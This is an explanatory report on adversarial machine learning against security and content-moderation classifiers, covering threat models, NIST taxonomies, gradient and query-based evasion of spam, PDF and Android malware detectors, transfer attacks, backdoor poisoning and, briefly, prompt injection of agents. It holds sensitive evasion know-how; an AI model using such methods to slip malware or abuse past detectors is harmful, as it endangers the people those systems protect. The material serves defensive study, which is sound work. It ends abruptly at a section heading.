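# Adversarial machine learning against cyber-social security systems: attacks and defences

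## The systems under attack and how attackers are described

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. It matters most where somebody gains from a wrong answer, and security is the clearest example. Models now classify programs as safe or harmful, hold back suspicious payments, filter email, hide posts, close accounts and compare faces with passport photographs. When a model stops a malicious program, fraudulent message or fake profile, the person who made it can change it and try again.

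### Cyber-social security

Cybersecurity in the narrow sense protects computers, networks and data. Cyber-social security also protects the people and communities who can be harmed through them. A group at the University of Bari in Italy set out the idea in two papers of 2025. Antoniol, Barletta and colleagues, in *Security and Rights in CyberSpace*, describe a field that studies how digital technology changes human behaviour and that builds infrastructure to protect society from the resulting threats. They divide it into five domains:

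- abuse of intimate partners by digital means, which includes psychological aggression, sexual aggression and stalking
- gender-based violence and stereotypes
- hate speech and falsehoods
- urban mapping and privacy, where the physical city meets the social networks and messaging apps that its inhabitants use
- ethical and political risks

The group counts these domains as "4 + 1" because the last one concerns the protectors. Data that helps find a stalker can also be used for surveillance, and work in all the other domains carries this risk.

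Three functions from ordinary security practice apply across the domains. Detection means recognising and predicting harmful events and shifts in behaviour. Response covers the procedures by which institutions cooperate after an event. Prevention starts by adding individuals and groups to the list of things that need protection, alongside software. Hate speech is the worked example. A language model trained on labelled posts flags new ones on X, YouTube or Telegram; further software ranks the flagged posts by severity and likely spread and routes them to the appropriate authorities; models of longer trends search for risky periods such as elections. *Cyber Social Security (CSS)*, the group's other paper (Antoniol, Battista and colleagues), gathers existing classifiers, including one for sexism in Spanish tweets, one for aggression in Italian tweets and one for Facebook posts by victims of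 domestic violence in crisis.

Much of this comes from "social cybersecurity", a research area that the Bari group credits to Kathleen Carley of Carnegie Mellon University and co-authors. *A Survey of Social Cybersecurity* (Mulahuwaish, Qolomany and colleagues, 2025), which Carley co-wrote, distinguishes the area from information security and cybersecurity. Information security protects all sensitive data, on paper or on disk. Cybersecurity is the part of information security that deals with computer systems, networks and digital data. Social cybersecurity is about human behaviour and the manipulation of people through digital channels. The Bari group's additions are mostly organisational: operating units for the three functions and a European legal framework for them.

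The Bari work belongs to SERICS, a publicly funded Italian research programme. The University of Cagliari's *Allegato Tecnico* (2023), a technical annex to the programme's strand on attacks and defences, lists the Cyber Social Security project alongside one on stealthy malicious software, one on network traffic and one called SOS AI, which studies attacks on machine-learning systems. Attacks can cross these project boundaries because a model that flags hate speech can be deceived in much the same way as a model that flags viruses. In this report, cyber-social security therefore also includes the ordinary cybersecurity detectors for malicious software, network intrusion, phishing and fraud.

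### From object to action

A security classifier is a model that scores an object, such as a file, message, account or face, and triggers an action when the score passes a threshold. For example, a program that arrives as an email attachment is a string of bytes. Software converts it into a list of numbers called features, such as the file's length, how often each byte value occurs and which operating-system functions the program calls. The model turns these features into a single score between 0 and 1. If the score is 0.93 and the system's owner has set the threshold at 0.90, the mail server quarantines the attachment. An analyst later confirms or overturns the verdict, and the file is added to the data on which the owner retrains the model. A social network processes posts in the same way, except that the features come from words instead of bytes and a moderator reviews the verdict.

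To get through, the attacker does not have to make the file look innocent. A fall from 0.93 to 0.89 is enough.

Nor is the file the only thing within reach. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025, list six capabilities that an attacker may hold. They fall on the pipeline like this:

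| Step | What an attacker may do there | NIST's term |
|---|---|---|
| Raw object | Alter the file, post or face before it arrives | Testing data control |
| Features and score | Change the code, or an outside library, that the system runs on | Source code control |
| Score | Tamper with the model's parameters, for instance as a supplier | Model control |
| Action | Submit trial objects and note which ones pass | Query access |
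| Retraining | Insert or modify training examples | Training data control |
| Retraining | Plant examples whose labels somebody else assigns | Label limit |

The last entry in the table is a limitation on an attacker who can add examples but cannot change their labels. Few attackers have every capability listed. A spammer controls the text of the messages and can open an account with the email provider to see what arrives, but may have no other capabilities.

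### False alarms and misses

A security classifier can raise a false alarm about a harmless object or miss a harmful one. Moving its threshold makes one error less common and the other more common. This tradeoff is worse than most people expect because harmful objects are rare.

Suppose that a detector scans 1,000,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. It catches 99% of the malicious files and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 99 malicious files and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in eleven is true. For half of the alerts to be true at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

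If attackers disguise half of the malicious files so that they score just under the threshold, defenders can lower it until those files trigger alerts again. If this raises the false-alarm rate to 1%, the detector produces about 10,000 false alerts for the same 99 true ones. At five minutes an alert, the analysts' work grows from about 92 hours to about 840. Security teams are not staffed for that workload, and analysts who face a hundred false alerts for each true one soon stop reading them closely. The number of alerts that the staff can handle therefore largely determines the threshold, and an attacker can aim just below it.

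These numbers are invented, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that anomaly detectors in cybersecurity do need very low rates of both errors. The same arithmetic shows why accuracy can mislead, since a program that called every one of the million files safe would be 99.99% accurate. Among the studies that Antoniol and colleagues collect, the one on domestic violence reports up to 94% accuracy in identifying victims from Facebook posts. No one can work out how many false alerts a helpline would receive without knowing how rare such posts are among those searched and how the errors divide between the two kinds. On the social side, a false alarm also removes someone's lawful post or closes their account.

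### Goal, knowledge and capability

Whether a classifier is secure depends on the attacker. A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The version that most of the field uses developed over a decade of work on spam and malware (malicious software), and *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) presents it in full.

They first sort attackers' goals by the kind of damage. An integrity violation lets something harmful through while the system keeps working normally for everyone else. An availability violation disrupts the system for its legitimate users. Given the base rates above, raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% is enough to overwhelm the analysts, even if the attacker hides no files. A privacy violation extracts information about the model, its users or its training data. This can be a first step towards evading a detector, since a good copy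 of the model lets the attacker test evasion attempts in private. Goals also differ in breadth, as some attackers need a particular file to pass, while others need only one of a thousand to pass.

Biggio and Roli describe an attacker's knowledge by four components: the training data *D*, the feature set *X*, the learning algorithm *f* and the trained parameters *w*. A white-box attacker knows all four, which is seldom realistic but gives the defender a worst case. A black-box attacker has no access to the model's internals and can at most submit objects and observe the results. Gray-box attackers fall in between. They typically know the features and the type of algorithm, collect similar data, train a substitute model and build the attack against it. This method depends on transfer, meaning that an input built against one model also works against another.

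Biggio and Roli are sceptical of attacks said to need no knowledge of the target. An attacker knows what a malware detector is for, and therefore roughly what its training data contained. The attacker must also have some idea of which changes can affect the detector's score. In their example, padding a program with code that never runs will not change the score from a detector that uses dynamic analysis, which runs the program and monitors its behaviour. The same padding may work against static analysis, which examines the file without running it.

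An attacker's capability has two parts, one of which is timing. Evasion means altering an input so that an already trained model classifies it wrongly, while poisoning means altering training data or labels so that the trained model works incorrectly. An evasion attacker has to disguise each new object because the model is unchanged, whereas the damage from poisoning lasts until somebody finds the bad data and retrains the model. A backdoor combines the two by poisoning a model so that it gives the attacker's chosen answer when a particular hidden trigger, such as a pattern in an image, is present. Biggio and Roli reproduce an example in which a model classifies a stop sign carrying the pattern as a speed-limit sign. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later input, to plant the pattern and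 then to show it.

The other part is how far the attacker can change things, which depends on whether the changes are made in feature space or problem space. Feature space consists of the numbers that a model computes from an object. Problem space consists of the real objects, such as programs, packets, posts and faces, which must still work after the attacker has altered them. An altered insult, for example, must still be an insult to the person who reads it. An attacker can subtract 3 from any number in feature space, but if that number counts a program's instructions, the change may mean removing three instructions that the program needs in order to steal anything. Attackers on static malware detectors therefore often only add instructions and never remove any, so the counts can only rise. Images are easier to alter because their features are the pixels themselves. Results obtained on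 images, or on bare lists of numbers, may thus overstate what an attacker can do to a program or a payment.

Biggio and Roli express the whole threat model as a single optimisation problem. The attacker starts with a set of objects *D*c, can make any of the altered versions in Φ(*D*c), and has knowledge θ. The best attack is the *D*′c in Φ(*D*c) that maximises *A*(*D*′c, θ), a measure of the attack's success. Evasion and poisoning are both instances of this problem, and differ in whether the attacker gives the altered objects to the finished model or adds them to its training set.

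Claims about defences also depend on which alterations Φ includes. Adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels, prepares it for the alterations in Φ that the defender anticipated. Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's decision, but it guarantees nothing about changes beyond that limit. Biggio and Roli want defenders to increase the attack's strength step by step and plot how performance falls, because the classifier that is more accurate without an attack may fail sooner under one. The test should also use an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

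### Origins

Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied spam filters that add up a weight for each word in a message. A spammer could defeat such a filter and keep the message readable by misspelling a few words with the heaviest "spam" weights and adding a few that are common in legitimate mail. In 2005 spammers began putting their text into images, which text-only filters could not read. In "Can machine learning be secure?" (2006), Barreno and colleagues considered the security of machine learning in general and classified attacks by whether they happen during training or afterwards. Poisoning is about as old as evasion. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and the first on spam filters to 2008.

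Many researchers then hoped that more complicated models would resist attack. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files built on a nonlinear model, and their most aggressive evasion succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious examples. Their attack failed because it was suited to simpler models, not because the model's transformation of its inputs was too hard to invert, as they suspected. A group that included Biggio and Roli soon evaded nonlinear models, including neural networks, by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the score fastest. Šrndić and Laskov later used that attack to show that PDF detectors of this kind were vulnerable. At about the same time Szegedy and colleagues, who were trying to understand what deep networks for image recognition had learned, found that almost invisible changes to images altered the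 networks' answers. Images attracted far more researchers than spam had, and many of them mistakenly dated the start of the field to 2014, an error that Biggio and Roli correct. The models under attack now include language models that read documents and take actions, and the official terminology has changed to cover them.

### The NIST taxonomy

NIST has been trying to standardise that vocabulary since its first draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019). The draft that replaced it, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023), began the NIST AI 100-2 series. The March 2025 edition in that series classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It treats predictive systems, which include most security classifiers,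 separately from generative ones, which produce text or images. For generative systems it adds a fourth goal, misuse, where the attacker tries to get round the developer's restrictions on a model. Each attack also has an index number, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning, so that testers can state exactly which attacks they tested.

On 9 November 2026 NIST released a draft successor for public comment. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) keeps the old scheme, which will be familiar to readers who know the spam researchers' threat model. It classifies attacks by the type of machine-learning method, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

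According to the NIST (2026) bulletin announcing the draft, however, it concentrates on attacks on agentic systems and how to mitigate them, and has a new, separate index for these attacks. An agent is a model that can act as well as answer, for example by browsing the web or running commands on a computer. The 2025 edition gave agents one short section, after its discussion of prompt injection, which is text placed in content so that a language model reading the content follows it as an instruction. The shift matters in practice for cyber-social security because a deceived spam filter delivers a bad message, while a deceived agent screening the same mailbox may also be able to forward its contents.

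The draft also replaces "AI", the term used in the earlier series, with "SI", for super intelligence. It does not deal only with future systems, since its keywords are still artificial intelligence, evasion, data poisoning and chatbots. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December 2026, so terms and index entries may change.

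## How an evasive input is found

An attacker who wants a blocked message delivered has to decide what to change, and every change costs something. Evasion is therefore an optimisation problem. Let *x* be the original object as a list of features, *x*′ the altered version, *g* the model's "malicious" score and *d* the cost of turning one into the other. The attacker's problem is to

minimise *g*(*x*′) subject to *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *d*max

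and the attack succeeds if the lowest score within the budget falls below the threshold. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) stated the problem in this form in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, which they first presented in 2013.

### A spam filter with four words

Suppose a spam filter scores messages on only four words. It starts every message at −2.0, adds 2.0 if the message contains "prize" and 1.5 if it contains "claim", and subtracts 0.9 for "meeting" and 0.8 for "invoice". It blocks anything that scores above zero. A message with "prize" and "claim" scores 2.0 + 1.5 − 2.0 = +1.5, so the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to +0.6, which is still too high. Also adding "invoice" lowers it to −0.2, so the filter lets the message through.

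A spammer who can add only one word fails. Deleting "prize" would also work, with one change instead of two, but a prize scam that doesn't mention the prize will fool few people. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) represents such preferences with a cost function. The attacker starts from an ideal message *x* and changes it to *x*′. Each unit of change in feature *i* adds *a*ᵢ to the cost, so the total cost is the sum of *a*ᵢ|*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ|. If deleting a word of the sales pitch has a cost of 5 and adding a word has a cost of 1, the lowest-cost way to evade the filter is to add the two words, for a total of 2.

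Lowd and Meek's attacker looks for the lowest-cost change that lets the message pass, whereas the attacker in the formula above looks for the lowest score within a fixed budget. A defender can catch a message that scores −0.2 by lowering the threshold slightly, so Biggio and colleagues expect a sensible attacker to use the whole budget and score well below the threshold. Biggio and Roli later complained that many researchers thought of evasive inputs as minimally changed ones. The smallest successful change shows how sensitive a model is, but a security test should use the most damaging change that the budget allows.

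### Good words

In a "good word attack", a spammer adds words that the filter associates with legitimate mail. Spammers were already doing this when Lowd and Meek measured its effect in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, also from 2005. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Like the four-word filter, both added up weights, but over almost 290,000 features. One, a naive Bayes filter, set each weight from how often the feature occurred in spam and in legitimate mail. The other, a maximum-entropy filter, adjusted all the weights together to fit the labels.

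A spammer with no access to the filter has to guess which words to add. Adding random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained them that the filters had learned to treat them as evidence of spam. The most common English words helped, but a typical message needed between about 850 and 2,100 of them. Words that were much more frequent in news articles or online discussions than in spam worked far better. A spammer with an account behind the filter could do better still by sending test messages. The table gives the number of added words that let half of the blocked spam through, and the number of test messages needed to find them.

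| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| From public word counts | 112 words, no tests | 149 words, no tests |
| Any words that tests showed to be good | 59 words, 3,083 tests | 20 words, 4,262 tests |
| The best words that tests could find | 29 words, 61,982 tests | 9 words, 68,987 tests |

Without an attack, the maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But it was easier to defeat with test messages, because it gave some words very large weights, and a spammer who found those words needed few others.

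A spammer who could add up to 100 words cut the spam that the filters blocked by between 63% and more than 99%. Retraining on attacked messages restored the filters almost completely, but the spammer in that test kept using the same word lists. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter can be retrained faster than spammers can find new words. Both filters are now obsolete, but the same arithmetic applies to any model that adds up weights.

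### Following the gradient

A spammer can use a linear filter's weights to choose which words to add, and the weights are the same for every message. A neural network has no such list, because the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, so the attacker uses the gradient. The gradient, written ∇, gives a slope for each feature, which is how fast the score rises if that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. A linear filter's gradient is its list of weights, while a network's gradient is accurate only close to the current input. Training software already computes gradients to adjust a model's parameters, and an attacker with a copy of the model can use the same procedure to adjust the input.

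Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which does this in one step. It uses the loss *L*(*x*, *y*), a measure of how wrong the model's answer for *x* is when the correct label is *y*. Training lowers the loss by changing the model, while the attack raises it by changing the input:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*))

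Every feature moves by the same amount ε, up if the slope of the loss with respect to that feature is positive and down if it is negative. This raises the loss, which lowers the malicious score if the object is malicious.

In *ML Attack Models*, Lin, Dang and colleagues (2021) derive the formula in two steps. They first approximate the new loss *L*(*x* + δ, *y*) after a small change δ as *L*(*x*, *y*) + ∇ₓ*L* · δ, where the last term is a sum with one entry per feature. They then cap the change in each feature at ε, so the sum is largest when every feature moves by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. The cap on each feature is a limit in the L∞ norm. Attackers with other constraints use other norms, such as L0, which counts the changed features and suits a spammer who is adding words, or L2, which is straight-line distance.

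Tiny changes to an input can do a lot of damage because their effects add up. In a linear model with *n* features and weights of average size *m*, the attack changes each feature by ε and moves the score by ε*mn*. If ε = 0.01 and *m* = 0.1, the score shifts by about 0.8 for a small greyscale digit with 784 pixels, and by about 150 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains 150,528 numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, changing each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still read digits altered by that much.

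The inventors of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this explanation. If a network were close to linear around an input, its output would follow a nearly straight line as the input moved in the FGSM direction. The measured output instead had more bends in that direction than in a random one. FGSM therefore works, but not quite for the reason its inventors gave. The bends are also a reason to take shorter steps when searching for an evasive input.

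Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the slopes after each one:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*)))

Here α is the step size. The projection Π moves any feature more than ε from its original value back to the limit. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the limit and may repeat the run from other points in case one run gets stuck. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses for each image clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out isolated points that PGD never reaches and where the loss is much higher. PGD has since become a standard test, and defenders also use it to produce the attacked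 inputs for adversarial training.

*Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) ran both methods against a small network that reads handwritten digits. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table shows the percentage of digits the network still read correctly.

| Largest change to a pixel (ε) | After FGSM | After PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| 0.05 | 95.0 | 93.9 |
| 0.10 | 84.6 | 75.1 |
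| 0.15 | 60.2 | 32.5 |
| 0.20 | 27.9 | 6.0 |
| 0.30 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

Repetition makes little difference when ε is small but a large difference in the middle of the range. The PGD column probably understates the danger, because Hummel and colleagues used 20 steps of 0.01, which can move a pixel by at most 0.20. At ε = 0.15, a pixel that started at one end of its permitted range could not have reached the other end, 0.30 away.

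### Malicious PDF files

Biggio and colleagues brought gradient attacks to security before FGSM existed, and their work undermined confidence in nonlinear detectors. According to the survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), they were also the first to treat evading PDF malware detectors as an optimisation problem.

Their detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's internal structure. Deleting an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so the attack could only raise the counts. The budget *d*max was the number of keywords it could add. Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files and set each detector to raise false alarms on 0.5% of the harmless ones. They then followed the gradient downhill step by step, returning to the permitted region whenever a step left it.

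A linear detector almost always failed after 5 to 10 added keywords. Its gradient is constant, so the attack raised the count of the keyword with the most favourable weight until it reached its cap, then moved to the next. A nonlinear detector of the same family, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, withstood more added keywords, and neural networks looked much safer.

They were not, or at least not for a good reason. Far from the boundary a network's score can be almost flat, and an attack that follows the slope stops where there is no slope. Biggio and colleagues added a second term to the quantity that the attack minimises:

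*g*(*x*′) − (λ/*n*) Σ *k*((*x*′ − *x*ᵢ)/*h*)

The sum runs over *n* known harmless files *x*ᵢ. The function *k* is large when the altered file resembles one of them, *h* sets how close the resemblance has to be, and λ sets how much resemblance counts. Where the score gives no direction, this "mimicry" term moves the altered file towards files that the detector usually passes. The term made attacks on the neural networks much more successful, but it made attacks on the linear detector less efficient because it lengthened a route that was already direct.

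The experiment changed feature counts, not actual files, but Biggio and colleagues argued that making real files to match would be straightforward for these features. Its more lasting lesson for testing is that a gradient attack can fail either because the model is robust or because the gradient gives the attack no useful direction.

### Attacking without the gradient

Few attackers outside a company have a copy of its model. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) divides attackers into those who have the model's gradient, those who see only its score, and those who see only its yes-or-no verdict. Almost any model can produce a score, but deployed products often return only the verdict.

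A model's score is nearly as useful to an attacker as its gradient, but slower to use. In the four-word filter, a spammer who adds "meeting" and sees the score fall from 1.5 to 0.6 learns that word's weight from one extra query. With a nonlinear model, the attacker can estimate the slope for one feature by changing it slightly and dividing the change in score by the change in the feature. Doing this for every pixel of a 784-pixel digit image takes 785 queries for a single step. Random search, in which the attacker tries a change, keeps it if the score falls and otherwise tries another, can take fewer queries.

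If the same spammer sees only verdicts, he learns nothing by adding "meeting", because the filter blocks the message both before and after. Lowd and Meek solved this by first finding a message on the borderline. Their algorithm takes one message that the filter delivers and one that it blocks, and turns the first into the second a word at a time until the verdict flips. It then adds dictionary words, one by one, to the version that the filter only just blocks, and any word that gets it delivered is a good word. For example, adding "invoice" flips the verdict on a message that the four-word filter scores at +0.6, but not on one that it scores at +1.5.

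Lowd and Meek used these searches to obtain the test counts in the table of good words. Whether a search is worthwhile depends on the target. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million emails through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. The provider may also notice the tests and block them.

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012) extended the approach beyond linear models to classifiers for which either the blocked or the permitted objects form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. An attacker can find an evasive input that requires nearly the smallest possible change without first reconstructing the classifier's boundary, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features.

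### Transfer from a substitute

An attacker can also use the gradient of a substitute model to find an input that evades it, then rely on that input transferring to the target. This may need no queries to the target, only similar data and a reasonable idea of the target's features. It also works against models that have no useful gradient, such as decision trees, whose scores change in steps.

In the PDF experiments, attacks using substitute models trained on only 100 files worked almost as well as attacks with full access to the detector. However, these attackers had the advantage of using the same features and type of model as the target, drawing their files from the same collection, and labelling them with the target's verdicts.

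Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, tested what happens when the attacker guesses wrong about the target's dataset source, model architecture or class balance, the three conditions the acronym stands for. The tasks were telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they collected one set of images through Bing and another through Google. They trained networks of three designs on each set, with the smaller class making up 50%, 40%, 30% or 20% of the images, which gave 72 models. They then built attacks on each model and tried them on every model for the same task. Including some simpler image edits, they ran about 13,000 tests.

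Architecture mattered most. Attacks worked best when the substitute and the target had the same architecture, even if their training images came from different search engines. When the architectures differed, most attacks almost stopped working, and crude edits that need no model, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square, were often the better choice. No architecture stood out as the best substitute, so an attacker who does not know the target's architecture has no reliable one to pick.

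Class imbalance made evasion easier in one direction than the other. In the task with men and women, when the smaller class made up only 20% of the target's training images, attackers could reliably get images of that class classified as the larger one, whatever the balance of their own data. Getting images of the larger class classified as the smaller one was extremely hard. Malicious objects are usually the rare class in security data, so the imbalance would favour the attacker. The source of the images had a weaker effect. Success rates for the two sources nearly overlapped for cats and dogs and differed somewhat for men and women.

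Attacks also transferred better on the task that the models found hardest, which is a bad sign for security, where many tasks are harder than telling a bike from a motorbike. However, these results come from image models with designs from 2016 or earlier. The attacks could also degrade an image quite visibly, since they only had to keep an average similarity score of at least 0.4, where 1 means identical. Even so, many attacks failed to transfer between architectures, which suggests that success against a substitute is weak evidence of success against an unfamiliar target.

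### Words, programs and packets

A pixel's value can change by a tiny amount, such as from 0.500 to 0.507, but text, network traffic and programs change only in whole steps. A word is either in a message or not, a packet cannot grow by a third of a byte, and a program cannot call a function 1.4 times. Following the gradient may therefore lead to a point that corresponds to no real message, packet or program, so the attacker has to search among real ones.

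Biggio and colleagues describe two ways to choose each step. The attacker can try every permitted small change and keep the one that lowers the score most, which takes many evaluations. With a gradient, the attacker can instead pick the permitted change that best matches the gradient's direction. With either method, one change may affect several features. Adding a page to a PDF raises several keyword counts, and altering one byte changes every short byte sequence that contains it. For features like these, Biggio and colleagues suggest altering the real object at each step and recomputing its features, instead of choosing ideal feature values first and then trying to build an object that has them.

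There are about 10³⁷ ways to choose ten words from a dictionary of 23,000. An attacker who knows the weights of a linear filter can skip nearly all of these combinations by picking the ten words with the best weights. The search is much harder when the weights are hidden. Lowd and Meek proved that if features can take any value, an attacker who sees only verdicts can estimate every weight of a linear classifier with a manageable number of queries. The easiest attack then changes a single feature, the one with the most weight relative to the difficulty of changing it. If features are only present or absent, even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

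An attacker can settle for a nearly minimal set of changes. Lowd and Meek's algorithm starts from a message that gets through and undoes its changes one at a time, or replaces two changes with one, as long as the message still passes. It stops when it can do neither. If all changes are weighted equally, the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. Against the Hotmail-trained filters, more than half of the results were within 17% of the minimum, and the worst was 50% above it. With the full dictionary, a typical attack took 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy.

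Hummel and colleagues also tested a spam filter built on the compact language model DistilBERT. It classified 98.75% of text messages correctly, almost the same accuracy as their digit reader. They altered a few spam messages by swapping characters, adding stray spaces and appending a polite phrase. The filter still caught every message it had caught before, and one it had originally missed became obvious spam after the character swaps.

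The digit reader and the filter were equally accurate on clean data but performed very differently under attack. However, the two attacks were not equally strong. PGD used the digit reader's gradient 20 times for every image, while the changes to the text were fixed in advance and used no information about the filter. Hummel and colleagues present the text experiment as a test of sensitivity and cite earlier work in which carefully chosen edits fooled language models of the same family. Lowd and Meek had found a similar gap within a single filter, where random words made spam easier to catch but nine well-chosen words let half of it through.

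## Evading malware detectors

A spammer can add words almost anywhere in a message without spoiling it. In a program, however, one misplaced byte will usually corrupt the whole file, as Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022) point out in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*. An attacker therefore has to find changes that fool the detector and leave the program working.

### What the detectors read

Static detectors read a program's file, while behavioural (dynamic) detectors run the program in an isolated environment called a sandbox. Behaviour is harder to disguise, because scrambled code and code loaded only at run time must still run eventually. But running every program takes time and computing power, and *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes it as impractical in most uses. Some malware also detects the sandbox and delays its malicious behaviour. Static analysis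 is therefore usually the first line of defence.

A Windows program consists of headers, which tell the operating system how to load the file, and sections, which hold the code, constants and other data. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on two well-known static detectors of such files. MalConv is a neural network that takes in raw bytes, up to the first megabyte in the version used. GBDT is a collection of decision trees that uses 2,381 features, including header fields, byte frequencies, text strings, section sizes and imported functions. On 15,000 malicious and 15,000 harmless programs, GBDT caught 95% of the malware and MalConv caught 69%, with respective false-alarm rates of 3.9% and 3.5%, which few working products could tolerate.

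Behavioural detectors often analyse a program's sequence of API calls, which are requests to the operating system, for instance to write to a file.

An Android app's package contains compiled code and a manifest, which declares the app's components and the permissions it requests. DREBIN, a static detector from 2014 that researchers still use as a baseline, turns the package into a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests a certain permission or contains a certain network address. In a 2025 competition, the list had 1,461,078 entries. DREBIN's model adds up feature weights, like the spam filters of 2005. Newer detectors use a function call graph, in which each node is one of the app's functions and each arrow shows one function calling another.

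### From features back to a program

Changing even one feature of a malicious program to evade a detector can stop the program from doing its job. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an attacker who replaces a call to write a file with a call to read one.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, put the difficulty in mathematical form. Let *z* be the program and φ the procedure that computes its features, so that *x* = φ(*z*). A feature-space attack finds a change δ such that the detector accepts *x* + δ. For images, the attacker can trace the gradient back through φ to the pixels. For programs φ usually has neither an inverse nor a gradient, so the attacker searches among real programs for a sequence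 of transformations **T** that minimises

*f*(φ(**T**(*z*)))

where *f* falls below zero once the detector gives the wrong answer. The altered program **T**(*z*) has to satisfy four constraints:

- Available transformations: the attacker can use only changes that software can make automatically.
- Preserved semantics: the altered program must still do what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so researchers run the same tests on both.
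- Plausibility: the program must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the change must survive any cleaning that happens before the model reads the file, such as the removal of code that can never run.

Meeting these constraints also changes features that the attacker did not intend to change. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as η, so the resulting program has the features *x* + δ + η. Suppose that adding a function call typical of harmless apps would by itself lower the score by 0.8. The call needs valid arguments and its library, and if these raise the score by 0.5, the score falls by only 0.3. Side effects can also help the attacker, but they vary between programs and generally cannot be calculated in advance.

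Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an evasive program can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the same constraints, so if no feature-space attack can beat a detector, no real program can evade it either. A successful feature-space attack does not show that anyone could build the malware unless the attacker can also set the features to any permitted values, as with pixels in an image.

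### Transplanted code in Android apps

Pierazzi and colleagues tested whether the constraints protect detectors in practice by building an attack that satisfies them. Their software takes working pieces of code from harmless apps, with everything each piece needs to run, and inserts them into a malicious app. Each insertion sits behind a condition that is always false, so the new code never runs and the malware behaves as before. Static analysis cannot easily tell that the condition is false, which keeps a cleaning step from deleting the code. Before using a piece, the software measures its side effects in a nearly empty app and discards it if it would raise the score overall.

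In the experiments, the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. The two targets were DREBIN and Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Both were trained on part of a collection of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Without an attack, DREBIN caught 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps and Sec-SVM only 4,108. The attack evaded both detectors with every app that the software managed to alter. This 100% success rate excludes apps on which the underlying analysis tool crashed. The altered apps were tested only by installing and starting them on an emulator, so a few may have had hidden faults. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than about 33 minutes.

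Evading Sec-SVM took more feature changes than evading DREBIN, as its designers intended. But one piece of transplanted code changes many features at once, so the altered apps were similar in size and complexity to those that evaded DREBIN. The number of features an attacker has to change can therefore be a poor measure of how much work evasion takes.

### The 2025 Android competition

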